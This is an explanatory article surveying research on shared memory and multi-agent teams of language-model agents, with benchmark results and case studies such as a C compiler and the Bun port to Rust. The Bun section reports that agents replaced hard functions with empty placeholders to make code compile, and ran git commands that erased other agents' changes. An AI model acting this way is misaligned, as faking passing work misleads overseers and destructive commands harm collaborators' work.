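Zeng and colleagues trained the two small models in advance, on about 25,000 examples of revising a note and 6,500 of organizing a tree. A larger model proposed the revisions. The researchers kept a revision only if it turned a failed attempt into a success when they replayed the question, or if it shortened the note and the attempt still succeeded. They then fixed the small models' weights, and they never changed the backbones' weights. After that, only the bank grew, as agents worked through 1,000 construction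 questions. Finally, the researchers froze the bank and tested agents on other questions, with one attempt at each and no revision of notes.

### Own experience and borrowed experience

The main test has 4,538 questions from eleven benchmarks. Zeng and colleagues ran it in two harnesses, Codex and DeepSeek-Harness, each with two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma4-31B. The table shows how much the average score across the benchmarks rose with the 2-billion-weight memory models.

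| Bank that the tested system reads | Compared with | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| One it built itself | No memory | 1.7 to 4.9 |
| One that a system with another backbone or harness built | No memory | 3.2 and 4.2 |
| Its own, after another harness added to it | Its own, before the additions | 2.1 and 3.2 |

The first row measures the benefit of having a memory, since each system learned only from its own work. The gains are also uneven. Nearly half of the 4.9 points comes from MATH-Vision, where Codex with Qwen rose from 20.4 to 45.2.

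The second row, where Codex with Qwen built the bank, is the most direct test of transfer. Codex with Gemma gained 3.2 points from that bank, about three-quarters of the 4.2 points it gained from its own. DeepSeek-Harness with Qwen gained 4.2 points, compared with 3.0 from its own bank. The averages come without margins of error, so the ranking is uncertain, but the lessons clearly had some use outside the system that produced them.

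The gains were smaller with a stronger backbone. Codex with GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, improved by 1.7 to 6.0 points on each of four benchmarks, for an average of 3.5, whereas Codex with Qwen had gained an average of 10.8 points on the same four. This fits the earlier results in which newer models had less to gain from stored experience.

For the third row, one harness built a bank from 1,000 questions. The other harness used that bank while it worked through a further 1,000 questions, and added its own lessons. The first harness then ran the test twice, once with the original bank and once with the extended one. Codex's score rose from 53.5 to 55.7 and DeepSeek-Harness's from 53.4 to 56.6. Both runs used Qwen, the same 4,388 questions, one retrieval and one attempt per question. Because both runs had a memory, any benefit from simply having advice in the prompt cancels out. The third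 row therefore measures what another system contributes better than a comparison with no memory would.

The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because the extended bank draws on twice as many questions. Codex might have gained the same 2.1 points by working through the second thousand questions itself. Zeng and colleagues accurately describe their result as the overall effect of evolving and expanding the bank. A third run, in which the original harness extends its own bank with the same questions, would show how much the change of contributor matters.

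Codex's gain looks less impressive when broken down by benchmark. About 60% of it comes from MP-DocVQA, a test on multi-page documents, where the additions from DeepSeek-Harness raised its score from 66.1 to 80.3. Codex had scored 79.5 on this benchmark without memory, so most of this increase only reversed the harm done by its own memory bank. Over the other ten benchmarks, Codex gained an average of 0.9 points.

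The effect of added lessons also depends on which system contributes them. On both ParseBench and MATH-Vision, the stronger system did worse after the weaker one contributed. Codex was stronger on ParseBench, and its score fell from 63.4 to 58.9 after DeepSeek-Harness added lessons, while Codex's additions raised DeepSeek-Harness from 52.3 to 65.9. DeepSeek-Harness was stronger on MATH-Vision, and its score fell from 56.6 to 53.4 after Codex added lessons, while Codex hardly changed. Recording the source of each lesson would help here too, if agents also knew how well that source does on the type of task.

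Two rounds of additions allow only a crude check for compounding, in which early lessons make later ones more valuable. Codex gained 4.9 points from the first thousand questions and 2.1 from the second, while DeepSeek-Harness gained 3.0 and then 3.2. Neither pair of gains suggests compounding, but two rounds are too few to tell, and the contributor changed between them.

### Pools of conversations and trajectories

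In an older design, *INMS* (Gao and Zhang, 2024; revised October 2026), several agents add to and read from a shared pool of conversational memories as they work, without waiting for one another. The system filters new memories before storing them, and its retriever adapts to past interactions. Gao and Zhang report better performance on three datasets. An open pool lets agents benefit from each other's work immediately, whereas EpiCon's agents have to wait for the next construction phase. But with an open pool, an agent's score depends partly on what the others have written by then. EpiCon's frozen bank gives every tested system the same lessons, which makes the systems easier to compare.

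*Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026) shares experience in a rawer form, as pieces of successful trajectories up to five steps long. The index entry for each piece describes the task, the preceding steps and what the agent could see at that moment. An agent in the middle of a task searches with its own recent steps and receives the next few steps that another agent took from a similar position. It can therefore ask for help when it gets stuck, rather than depending on advice chosen before it started.

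EpiCon tested 34 models as users of the store. On ALFWorld's household tasks, average success rose from 47% without retrieval to 55% with it. It reached 64% when a small ranking model, trained on which pieces had helped in earlier runs, chose among the search results. That figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of three ranking models. On WebArena, success rose from 18.2% to 20.5%, or two more tasks out of 88, and none of the ranking models improved on that. In separate measurements on individual models, retrieval reduced the tokens used per successful task by 11% to 34%, even though the retrieved steps add tokens to the prompt.

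The baseline is again an agent with no memory. Comparing the common store with 34 private ones would show how much of the gain depends on sharing. Kim and colleagues offer some indirect evidence that variety helps. Three models supplied 98.6% of the ALFWorld store, yet nearly a third of the pieces agents retrieved came from the other 31 models.

Agents also benefited from trajectories of weaker models, and the difference in ability between the model that produced a trajectory and the one that used it had no significant effect. This seems to conflict with EpiCon's results on ParseBench, but Kim and colleagues store only successful attempts, which are useful whichever model made them. EpiCon's bank stores lessons, which are interpretations of what happened, and a weaker system may interpret it badly.

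It is less clear how similar the tasks must be. When agents could retrieve only from other types of household task, they still succeeded 60% of the time. The retrieved pieces can show which commands the simulator accepts and how to search a room, whatever the goal. The test tasks may also share layouts with the stored tasks, so this is transfer within one familiar environment.

### Text and weights as shared memory

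All three designs share experience as text or images that go into the prompt. The alternative is to train one model on all users' experience, so that each user's work changes the shared weights. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) compares the two approaches on the same puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, the solver must work out the rule that turns one colored grid into another. Each user gets a stream of 200 puzzles based on 25 rules, and each rule comes back several times with a new grid.

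The solver may request up to eight demonstrations and submit up to eight wrong answers per puzzle. Each costs one unit, and a failed puzzle costs all 16. After the stream, the researchers freeze whatever the system has learned. They test it on new grids for the old rules and then on 100 puzzles with rules it has never met. The saving is

saving = (cost with memory wiped − cost with memory kept) / cost with memory wiped

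The main learner is Qwen3.5-9B, which has 9 billion weights, and its teacher is a stronger model, GLM-5.3 Flash. In the text version, the teacher plays the stream and leaves notes and programs for Qwen. In the weight version, the teacher writes its own replies to situations that Qwen reached during Qwen's attempts. Training then adjusts an adapter, a set of extra weights attached to Qwen, to make such replies more likely. The table shows Qwen's savings in prime-agent, the experiment's main harness.

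| What Qwen learns from | Saving on old rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Its own notes | −1% | −1% |
| Teacher's notes, with instructions on using them | 34% | −5% |
| All the teacher's files, in every prompt | 64% | 2% |
| Weight training, one user | 57% | 29% |
| Weight training, two users | 55% | 40% |
| Weight training, four users | 51% | 39% |

For rules that Qwen had met before, text worked about as well as training, provided Qwen saw it. The difference between 64% and 57% is within the margin of error. For new rules, text gave no measurable benefit. This isn't surprising for the teacher's files, since a program that solves one puzzle doesn't solve another. But Lenton and colleagues also asked the teacher to write Qwen a letter with whatever would help most on future puzzles, including unseen ones, and the letter didn't help on new rules either. In another test, they gave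 GLM itself a library of the 131 small functions used to build the stream's rules. GLM used the library in fewer than a tenth of the test puzzles and saved nothing.

With one user, training drew on 21,047 replies from the teacher, totaling 21.3 million tokens, while the letter had only 1,784. The replies were 162 times what fits in Qwen's context window. Training took 263 GPU-hours and cost about $1,250, including the teacher's replies. The experiment used fairly small models on the easiest set of ARC puzzles, and a stronger model might get more out of general advice.

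Lorica reports that when two users shared one learner in this experiment, success on unseen puzzles rose from about 18% to 62%. The same training with a single user raised success from 19% to 49%, so most of the rise doesn't come from sharing, and the second user added about 13 points. The second user also brought 25 more rules, so one user with 50 rules might have done just as well. Four users brought 100 rules and saved no more on the test than two did.

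Part of the rise came from learning to use the harness. Untrained Qwen solved 18 of the 100 unseen puzzles in prime-agent but 31 in a simple loop without coding tools. Removing this handicap would account for 13 of the 44 points, or about 30%. This estimate is rough, because a model that has mastered the harness may also use its tools to solve puzzles it couldn't solve in the simple loop. Untrained Qwen made a basic mistake on 35% of puzzles, answering before it had seen a single demonstration. The model trained with one user never did this. Giving untrained Qwen the teacher's playing rules raised its score from 13–26 puzzles per run to 22–33. Training with one user raised it to 47–52, so the model had learned more than good habits in the harness.

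EpiCon's text helped on new questions, while the notes in Continual-ARC did not help with new rules. This is probably because EpiCon's new questions come from the same benchmarks as the questions used to build its bank, so they often call for the same procedures and output formats. That makes them more familiar than Continual-ARC's new rules, though less familiar than its old ones. On ReasonMap, the transit-map benchmark, Zeng and colleagues tested only on maps that had not been used to build the bank, and systems with their own banks gained only 0.5 to 1.9 points.

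Text has practical advantages that these scores don't capture. Anyone can open a bank, read a lesson and delete it, although other agents may already have acted on it or copied it. Individual lessons can't be deleted from an adapter, so removing one bad example properly means retraining without it. Lenton and colleagues saved every version of their adapter and can return to an earlier one, but this also discards everything that all users taught the model afterwards. They also mention, but did not measure, the privacy risk that something the model learned from one user will reach another. With text, a developer can keep a user's notes in a private store.

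An adapter also works only with the model it was trained for. To teach a different model, a team would have to train again from the saved records. Text can move to another model without training, as can the evolved harness code of Group-Evolving Agents, a system covered later. A team whose members use different agents can therefore share text directly, but not adapters. Shared weights make more sense for a team that runs a single open model and often meets unfamiliar problems of the same general kind.

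## Dividing one task among many agents

In EpiCon and Continual-ARC, agents benefited from work that others had already finished. Agents can also divide up a task that is still in progress. Suppose a user wants the names of every board member at 60 companies, and researching each company means reading 10,000 tokens. One agent would have to read 600,000 tokens, three times what fits in a 200,000-token context window, so its harness would have to drop or condense most of the early pages. Ten agents with six companies each would read 60,000 tokens apiece and could keep every page in context. They would also work in parallel, so the job might take about a tenth as long.

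A workflow can also give agents different roles, such as writing code and checking it. A checker with its own context window hasn't read the writer's reasoning, so it may be less likely to accept the writer's mistakes. But *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) warns that copies of one model under different role names don't automatically provide independent evidence, and that a critic is not an external check if it reads the same misleading context as the writer. Agreement among agents is therefore weak evidence when they share a model or have read the same material.

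### An orchestrator's cycle

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes the system behind Claude's research feature. A lead agent acts as the orchestrator, and subagents do the searching.

The lead agent first makes a plan and saves it outside its context window, because the harness cuts off anything beyond 200,000 tokens. It then starts several subagents, typically three to five, and gives each one an objective, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and the limits of its task. Each subagent searches, judges the results, searches again and returns its findings. The lead agent reads these and decides whether to start more subagents or stop. Once the lead agent has enough information, a separate citation agent matches the claims in the report to the documents that support them.

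The quality of the work depends heavily on how well the lead agent describes each part of the task. In an early version, it gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the 2021 shortage of car chips while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions, so Anthropic added rules for matching effort to the question. A simple fact needs one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents, and complex research might need more than ten. The lead agent waits for every subagent in a batch to finish, so one slow search can delay the whole report.

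With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and the cheaper Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal test. This is a relative gain, and Anthropic doesn't give the scores, so it could mean a rise from 10% to 19% or from 40% to 76%. The system did especially well on broad questions with many separate parts, such as Anthropic's example of finding the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Running subagents and tools in parallel also cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

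The team used far more tokens, though. Anthropic reports that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information online, the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variance in scores. The 90.2% gain comes from a different test, so the 80% figure can't be used to work out how much of that gain was due to tokens. But Anthropic writes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". It doesn't report a comparison with a single agent given four times the usual token budget.

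### Five arrangements on six benchmarks

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using the same instructions and tools and trying to hold the budget fixed. In an independent team, the agents work separately and the harness joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator assigns the parts and checks the results. In a decentralized team, the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate. A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also allows some direct messages between members. The researchers tested 260 combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

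The table shows the single agent's average success rate and how much two of the team arrangements changed it, in relative terms.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Terminal commands | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Bug fixing (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
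| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |

Decentralized teams did best on web research (+9%) and office tasks (+6%). Across all teams and benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%, so adding agents without considering the task would not help on average.

The difference between finance and Minecraft comes from how the tasks divide. To assess a merger, one agent can read the news and regulatory announcements, another can read the company's filings, and a third can study the effect on operations. None of them has to wait for the others. To make a stone wall in Minecraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall in three turns. A centralized team assigned the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. The first two jobs were unnecessary, and the messages about them used up the budget.

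Kim and colleagues also estimate that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. This is plausible, since a strong agent leaves less to improve and a team still has to coordinate. But the figure depends on an estimated effect of team size that is not statistically distinguishable from zero, so the threshold could be well above or below 45%. The table also has exceptions on both sides. Decentralized teams did better than a single agent that completed 62.9% of office tasks, and centralized teams did worse than a single agent that completed only 34.4% of terminal tasks. How well a task divides seems to matter at least as much as how hard it is.

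In their best-known result, Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. An orchestrator that checks the parts can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer, whereas an independent team passes every mistake on. But the amplification figures are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause in the agents' trajectories. They can't be ratios of failed tasks, because a single agent already fails 53.4% of the time and 17 times that would exceed 100%. Independent teams failed 63.0% of tasks, 1.18 times as many as the single agent, and the other three arrangements failed about as often as it did. The ranking therefore gives some support for having a checker, but the amplification figures are misleadingly large.

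Independent teams also had a handicap that a real system could avoid, because their harness didn't hold a vote or pick the best answer. Their results show how teams perform when nobody compares the answers, but provide little evidence about the value of making several separate attempts.

The token budgets may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues write that they matched the total number of reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per attempt. Single agents succeeded 46.6% of the time and hybrid teams 45.2%, so with equal budgets they should have had nearly the same number of successes per thousand tokens. But Kim and colleagues report 67.7 for single agents and 13.6 for hybrid teams. The hybrid teams apparently used about five times as many tokens, perhaps because the limit applied to only part of what they wrote. The extra computation makes the poor results of teams look worse and may account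 for some of the gain in finance.

The cost of coordination rises faster than the number of agents. Kim and colleagues fit the number of turns to

turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. A team of six would need about 69 turns and a team of ten about 157, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. On a budget of 4,800 tokens, that leaves about 70 tokens per turn for the team of six and 31 for the team of ten, which is too few for much reasoning. In tests with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and the decentralized team with the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked earlier. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient size for building web applications at around eight agents, because each agent then uses the fewest tokens. The total still rises with every agent added, and the total is what the user pays for.

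Kim and colleagues' fitted formula picks the best of the five arrangements for 87% of the held-out cases, but it is less successful at explaining why that arrangement is best. A version that uses only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36.0% of the variation in held-out results, and adding all the measurements of messages, overlap and errors raises this to only 37.3%. The samples for bug fixing and terminal commands are also small, with 20 tasks per combination and margins of error of about 20 points.

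### Separating coordination from computation

A team's advantage over a single agent has two parts:

team's gain = (single agent with the team's budget − single agent) + (team − single agent with the team's budget)

The first bracket is the value of more computation, which a single agent could also have been given. Only the second is the value of coordination. Several comparisons from 2026 measure it, and most find it close to zero.

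*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares a single agent with five kinds of team, all given the same limit on thinking tokens. The questions required linking several facts, such as finding the city where a person's employer was founded. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% correctly on average, and the best type of team, in which two agents debate, answered 38.8%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent's lead over the best team shrank to 0.3 percentage points. Teams did better only when the limit was 100 tokens, which is too few for useful reasoning.

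Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M the messages that team members write from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary can't reveal more about the answer than the full text it came from. An agent that makes perfect use of the full text therefore does at least as well as one that reads only the messages.

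Real models don't make perfect use of their context. When Tran and Kiela replaced 70% of the tokens in the context with random ones, a team that worked through the question in steps did better than the single agent. Adding irrelevant sentences did not produce this reversal. The theorem is also less informative about agents with tools, which these experiments did not include. Anthropic's subagents report facts from pages that the lead agent has never read, so their messages give it new information. To be sure of matching the subagents, a single agent would have to read all of those pages, which might not fit in its context window.

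However, a team may not beat a single agent even when the task involves interacting with an environment. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) used automated search to improve either one agent or a three-role team on ALFWorld's household tasks, with the same total number of model calls. The single agent improved by 9.7 points and the team by 11.2, a difference of two tasks out of 134. Even with two to three times the computation, the team at best tied the single agent. *PACE* (2026) lists further comparisons with similar results. In one, covering 23 models and 5,500 runs, debate often tied with or lost to a majority vote among separate answers.

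*AgentRadio* (2026) is the main exception. It tests four agents that stay aware of one another's work during long tasks without having to stop and negotiate. The table gives its results with Claude Opus 4.6.

| System | Cost per task | Success |
|---|---|---|
| One agent, one run | about $3 | 32.3% |
| One agent, best of six runs | $17.76 | 37.9% |
| Four coordinated agents | $19.45 | 62.1% |

Here, extra computation accounts for 5.6 points of the gain and coordination for 24.2. Agents that divided the work but didn't otherwise coordinate did about as well as the six separate runs, at less than a third of the cost. Letting the agents follow each other's progress added 10.5 points over a version in which they had to stop and negotiate, but raised the cost by about a quarter. With a DeepSeek model, coordination added 19.4 points.

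A single agent might do better spending $18 on one long attempt with repeated checks than on six fresh attempts, which each start from nothing and may fail in the same way. Changing the model also made a large difference, as it did with memory. A single agent running the newer Opus 4.8 reached 57.2%, close to the score of the four agents running the older model.

These results are reasonably consistent if coordination helps only under certain conditions. The questions in Tran and Kiela's tests and the household tasks in ALFWorld are short enough for one agent to follow from start to finish. Financial research and AgentRadio's long tasks contain more work that agents can do in parallel. How much of the benefit of coordination remains at equal cost is still uncertain for most kinds of work.

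### A compiler built through a shared repository

On long programming projects, the code can serve as the team's memory. In February 2026, Anthropic researcher Nicholas Carlini published an experiment in which 16 Claude agents wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code in the C programming language into instructions a processor can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a setup with no orchestrator and no messages between agents. The agents shared only a repository, a store of files managed by the program git, which records every change and combines changes from different contributors.

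To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with the task's name to a folder in the repository. If two agents claimed the same task, git rejected the second claim and that agent had to choose another. The agent then worked on its own copy of the code, merged in the others' changes, sent back its result and deleted the claim. A new session then started with an empty context, so the agent had to learn about the project from the code and from notes on current progress. Agents stuck on a bug often kept a list of failed approaches. Each session could therefore build on earlier ones, much as the agents in Anthropic's memory experiments did with their folders.

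Carlini spent most of his effort on the tests used to measure progress, because agents working without supervision will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong. Late in the project, agents often broke existing features when they added new ones, so he set up automatic checks to prevent this. A full round of tests could take hours, so agents could also run a random sample of 1% or 10%. Each agent always got the same sample, so it could notice when one of its own changes had broken something. Different agents got different samples, so that together they covered everything. Some agents had special roles, such as merging duplicate code, improving speed or writing documentation.

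While hundreds of tests were failing, each agent could work on a different one. But compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, is one huge task. When the agents tried it, all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's changes (the lost updates described earlier), so they made no more progress than one agent would have.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler. His program compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC and a random selection with the new compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in that selection, and the agent could narrow the search by recompiling some of those files with GCC. Halving the number of possible files each time would find one faulty file among 1,000 in about ten attempts. Each agent had a different selection, so the agents found different bugs and could work in parallel again. Some pairs of files worked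 separately but failed together, and finding those required a further search.

The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000, or about $10 per session. It produced a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor and passed 99% of most compiler test suites. Willison (2026) reports in *The Claude C Compiler* that Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler toolkit LLVM, reviewed the code and was generally impressed.

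Progress then stalled a second time. One part of the code that starts Linux on ordinary PC processors must fit in 32 kilobytes. The compiler's version took over 60, so it calls GCC for that part. Its own assembler and linker, which turn compiled code into a finished program, remained unreliable. The programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations switched off. Carlini tried hard to fix several of these problems, but new features and repairs kept breaking features that already worked. He didn't publish a curve of progress against cost, but his account suggests that improvements became harder to make over time rather than compounding.

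### Porting Bun to Rust

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a larger project. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, wanted to move its 535,496 lines from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors automatically. He used models from his employer, Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

Sumner planned more of the work in advance than Carlini had. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, and Claude turned the discussion into a written guide. Agents then recorded in a second document how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Every later agent could consult both documents, so none had to repeat a decision that another agent had already made. After a trial on three files, the agents translated all 1,448.

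For each change, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for faults and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. In one case they found code that compiled without errors and looked plausible, but released memory that another part of the program was still using. Hiding the author's reasoning prevents the reviewer from simply accepting the author's explanation, though two copies of the same model are still not fully independent.

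The agents also interfered with each other's work. Within about two minutes of the start of the full run, some of them used git commands that set aside or erased changes in a folder that others were using. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid these commands and divided the work among four copies of the repository, with 16 agents on each. Later, when told to make the code compile, agents replaced difficult functions with empty placeholders. In response, he changed the reviewers' rules.

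Here too, the work was easiest to divide when there was a long list of separate faults. At one stage, the compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which a program sorted by component and distributed among 64 agents. Bun's existing tests were then the main protection against breaking earlier work. Because they are written in TypeScript, they could check both the Zig and Rust versions. Two days after the first full automatic run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23.

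| | C compiler | Bun port |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Opus 4.6 | Pre-release Claude Fable 5 |
| Agents at once | 16 | About 64 at peak |
| Time | Two weeks | 11 days |
| Lines of code | 100,000 | Just over 1 million added |
| Cost | Just under $20,000 | About $165,000 |
| Choice of tasks | Each agent chose its own | Sumner's programs assigned them |

The port passed all of Bun's tests, but users and developers later found 19 new faults, which the team fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. The software is in use, and Willison (2026) found the unreleased Bun's version number in his copy of Claude Code. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year for the same work, though the port's 11 days don't include later security reviews and cleanup.

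Neither project had a control group, so they show what these teams could do but not how much the teamwork contributed. One agent with the same model, tests and budget might have built as good a compiler, though it would have taken much longer. It would need 32 weeks to match the hours of 16 agents working nonstop for two weeks. It would avoid conflicts with other agents and might spend some of the money saved on improving the code. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026) sets up this kind of comparison for whole programs, with one agent and a team each working until a large budget runs out. It also restarts the single agent with an empty context, which helps separate the benefit of a fresh start from the benefit of working in a team.

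### A better team today and a better team tomorrow

A team of agents can outperform a single agent on the same budget without improving from one task to the next. To improve, it has to keep something from earlier tasks that helps with later ones, and none of the equal-budget studies above compares a team with and without what it kept. The 24.2 points that coordination added in AgentRadio could be the same on every task from the first onward.

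Anthropic's research system provides one small example of the second kind of improvement. An agent tested a faulty tool dozens of times, then rewrote the tool's description to warn of the problems it found. Later agents using the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. This gain lasts as long as the tool does, and a single agent could have produced it.

The two programming projects kept much more, but most of it is tied to one program. Notes on the C compiler's remaining bugs won't help anyone build a database. Sumner's translation guide and his rules for git and reviewers could help with another move from Zig to Rust, and teams that carry experience from task to task try to reuse this sort of material. To measure its value, one team could port a second program with the guide and rules while an identical team ported the same program without them. If the first team finished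 for $60,000 and the second for $100,000, the guide and rules would have cut the cost by 40%. Testing whether such savings compound would take several more ports.

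## Team size against accumulated experience: LLMA-Mem

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* compares spending tokens on more agents per task with spending them on letting a team learn from more tasks. The teams learn through LLMA-Mem, a memory system the paper introduces. The paper uses short benchmark tasks, which are cheaper to run than large ones. Having a team port one large program after another to see whether it improves would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

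### From one task to a procedure

LLMA-Mem stores three kinds of record. Episodes describe single tasks, including the actions, the result and the lessons. Procedures are strategies drawn from several successful episodes. Transactive records track how well each agent does on each type of task and which teams work well together. These records can be private to each agent, shared by the whole team, or mixed. In the mixed setup, agents keep their episodes private but share procedures and team statistics.

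Suppose a team of programming agents succeeds after one of them creates a basic version of the program before any discussion. A model call extracts one to three lessons, and the harness saves them with the episode. After every five tasks, the harness groups episodes with similar lessons. If a group contains at least two successes, another call writes a procedure from them.

One such procedure, from an agent running the open model Qwen3-32B, is based on seven episodes. In it, the first agent creates the program's files immediately, because other agents get errors when they try to edit files that don't exist. The second agent then agrees with the first on how to divide the program and adds what is missing. For a new task, the harness ranks procedures by their similarity to the task and their past success rate, and puts the top three in the prompt. If no procedure is relevant enough, it uses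 episodes instead.

This procedure had a record of 24 successes and 22 failures. The count doesn't show whether the procedure helped, since the tasks might have gone equally well without it. Much of its advice also concerns how the benchmark's file tools behave, which an agent needs to learn only once.

### A gain of about one point

The main test used 100 tasks in each of three areas from MultiAgentBench, a benchmark for teams of agents. The score, out of 100, is the average of two marks, one for the agents' work and one for their communication with each other. The table shows how much LLMA-Mem with private memory changed the score compared with no memory.

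| Model | Coding | Research | Database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +0.6 | +0.8 | +1.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +1.2 | +5.9 | +0.7 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | +0.3 | −0.6 | +2.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | +1.4 | +1.4 | +3.2 |

The median gain is 1.2 points. LLMA-Mem had the highest score in eight of the 12 cases, ahead of the benchmark's own memory (MARBLE) and A-Mem, a system that continually reorganises its notes. The paper also reports that LLMA-Mem cuts token use by up to 171.7% compared with these rivals. A cut of more than 100% is impossible, so the figure presumably means a rival used 2.7 times as many tokens as LLMA-Mem.

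These scores give early tasks much more weight than late ones. The researchers calculate the average score after each task and then average those averages:

AAS = (1/T) × Σ (S₁ + ... + Sᵢ)/i, summed over i = 1 to T

where Sᵢ is the score on task i and T is the number of tasks. The first score enters all 100 running averages and the last enters only one, so the first task counts about 519 times as much as the last. That is an odd way to measure learning, but it allows a rough check for compounding. If the benefit of memory grew over the sequence, a plain average of all tasks would show a larger gain than the table does. By my calculation from the published marks, the plain gain is larger in five cases, smaller in six and about the same in one. For DeepSeek on research, the best result in the table, it is 3.4 points instead of 5.9, so memory helped more on early tasks than on late ones.

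The gain also depends on the settings. On coding with Qwen3-32B, private memory scored 49.4, shared memory 48.6, no memory 48.0 and mixed memory 46.9. The researchers think private memory did best because a procedure for writing code can mislead an agent that checks code. But private memory scored below 48.0 when the harness wrote procedures every 2, 10 or 20 tasks instead of every 5. Only two of the six settings beat having no memory, and the main comparison used the best one. Part of its 1.4-point gain may therefore come from picking the highest-scoring of several noisy runs.

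### Larger teams and longer experience

The researchers ran teams of one, three, five and seven agents using LLMA-Mem through 16 research tasks. They plot the results as a surface over team size and number of tasks, but give numbers only for the whole sequence. The table shows the early-weighted score and, in the last row, average token use across the four models.

| | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents |
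|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 57.8 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 35.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 55.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.2 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 61.0 |
| Tokens per task | 46,000 | 123,000 | 214,000 | 280,000 |

Larger teams generally scored higher, and seven agents beat one with every model. But half of the score is for communication, and a single agent has no other agents to communicate with. On the score for the work alone, seven agents differed from one by only about a point with three of the four models, while using five to seven times as many tokens. With the fourth, Qwen3-next-80B, seven agents scored 15 points higher than one.

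Smaller teams overtook larger ones in a few places. With Claude, five agents pulled ahead of seven after about the fifth task and finished 0.4 points higher. With Qwen3-32B, three agents beat five by 0.8 points. Differences this small on 16 tasks could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that a smaller team can win when its memory supports better reuse of experience, but every team had the same memory design, so the experiment didn't test this. It also included no teams without memory, so scores could have risen over the sequence partly because the later tasks were easier. Because of the weighting, 48% of each score comes from the first three tasks, which the teams did before the harness had written any procedures.

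A fairer comparison would fix the total token budget. Sixteen tasks with seven agents use about 4.5 million tokens, enough for one agent to do 97 tasks. Researchers could then test that single agent against the seven-agent team on the same new tasks. Judging by the gains over 100 tasks, I expect the extra experience to add only a point or two on this scale.

### Memory for the orchestrator or the workers

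Designers of a team with an orchestrator can give memory to the orchestrator, to the worker agents, or to both. *LEGOMem* (Han, Couturier and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, compared these options on OfficeBench, a set of tasks with email, calendars, spreadsheets and documents. Each worker specialises in one application.

A team running GPT-4o first attempted 148 tasks without memory. A model then turned the team's 93 successes into 93 records of whole tasks, including the plans, and 250 records of individual steps. The orchestrator received the whole-task records, and each worker received records of its own kind of step. Han and colleagues then removed the memory from one part of the team at a time. The table gives the percentage of 152 other tasks that each team solved.

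| Who has memory | GPT-4o for all agents | GPT-4o orchestrator, GPT-4o-mini workers |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 45.8 | 35.3 |
| Workers only | 49.8 | 35.3 |
| Orchestrator only | 53.3 | 47.6 |
| Both | 58.4 | 48.0 |

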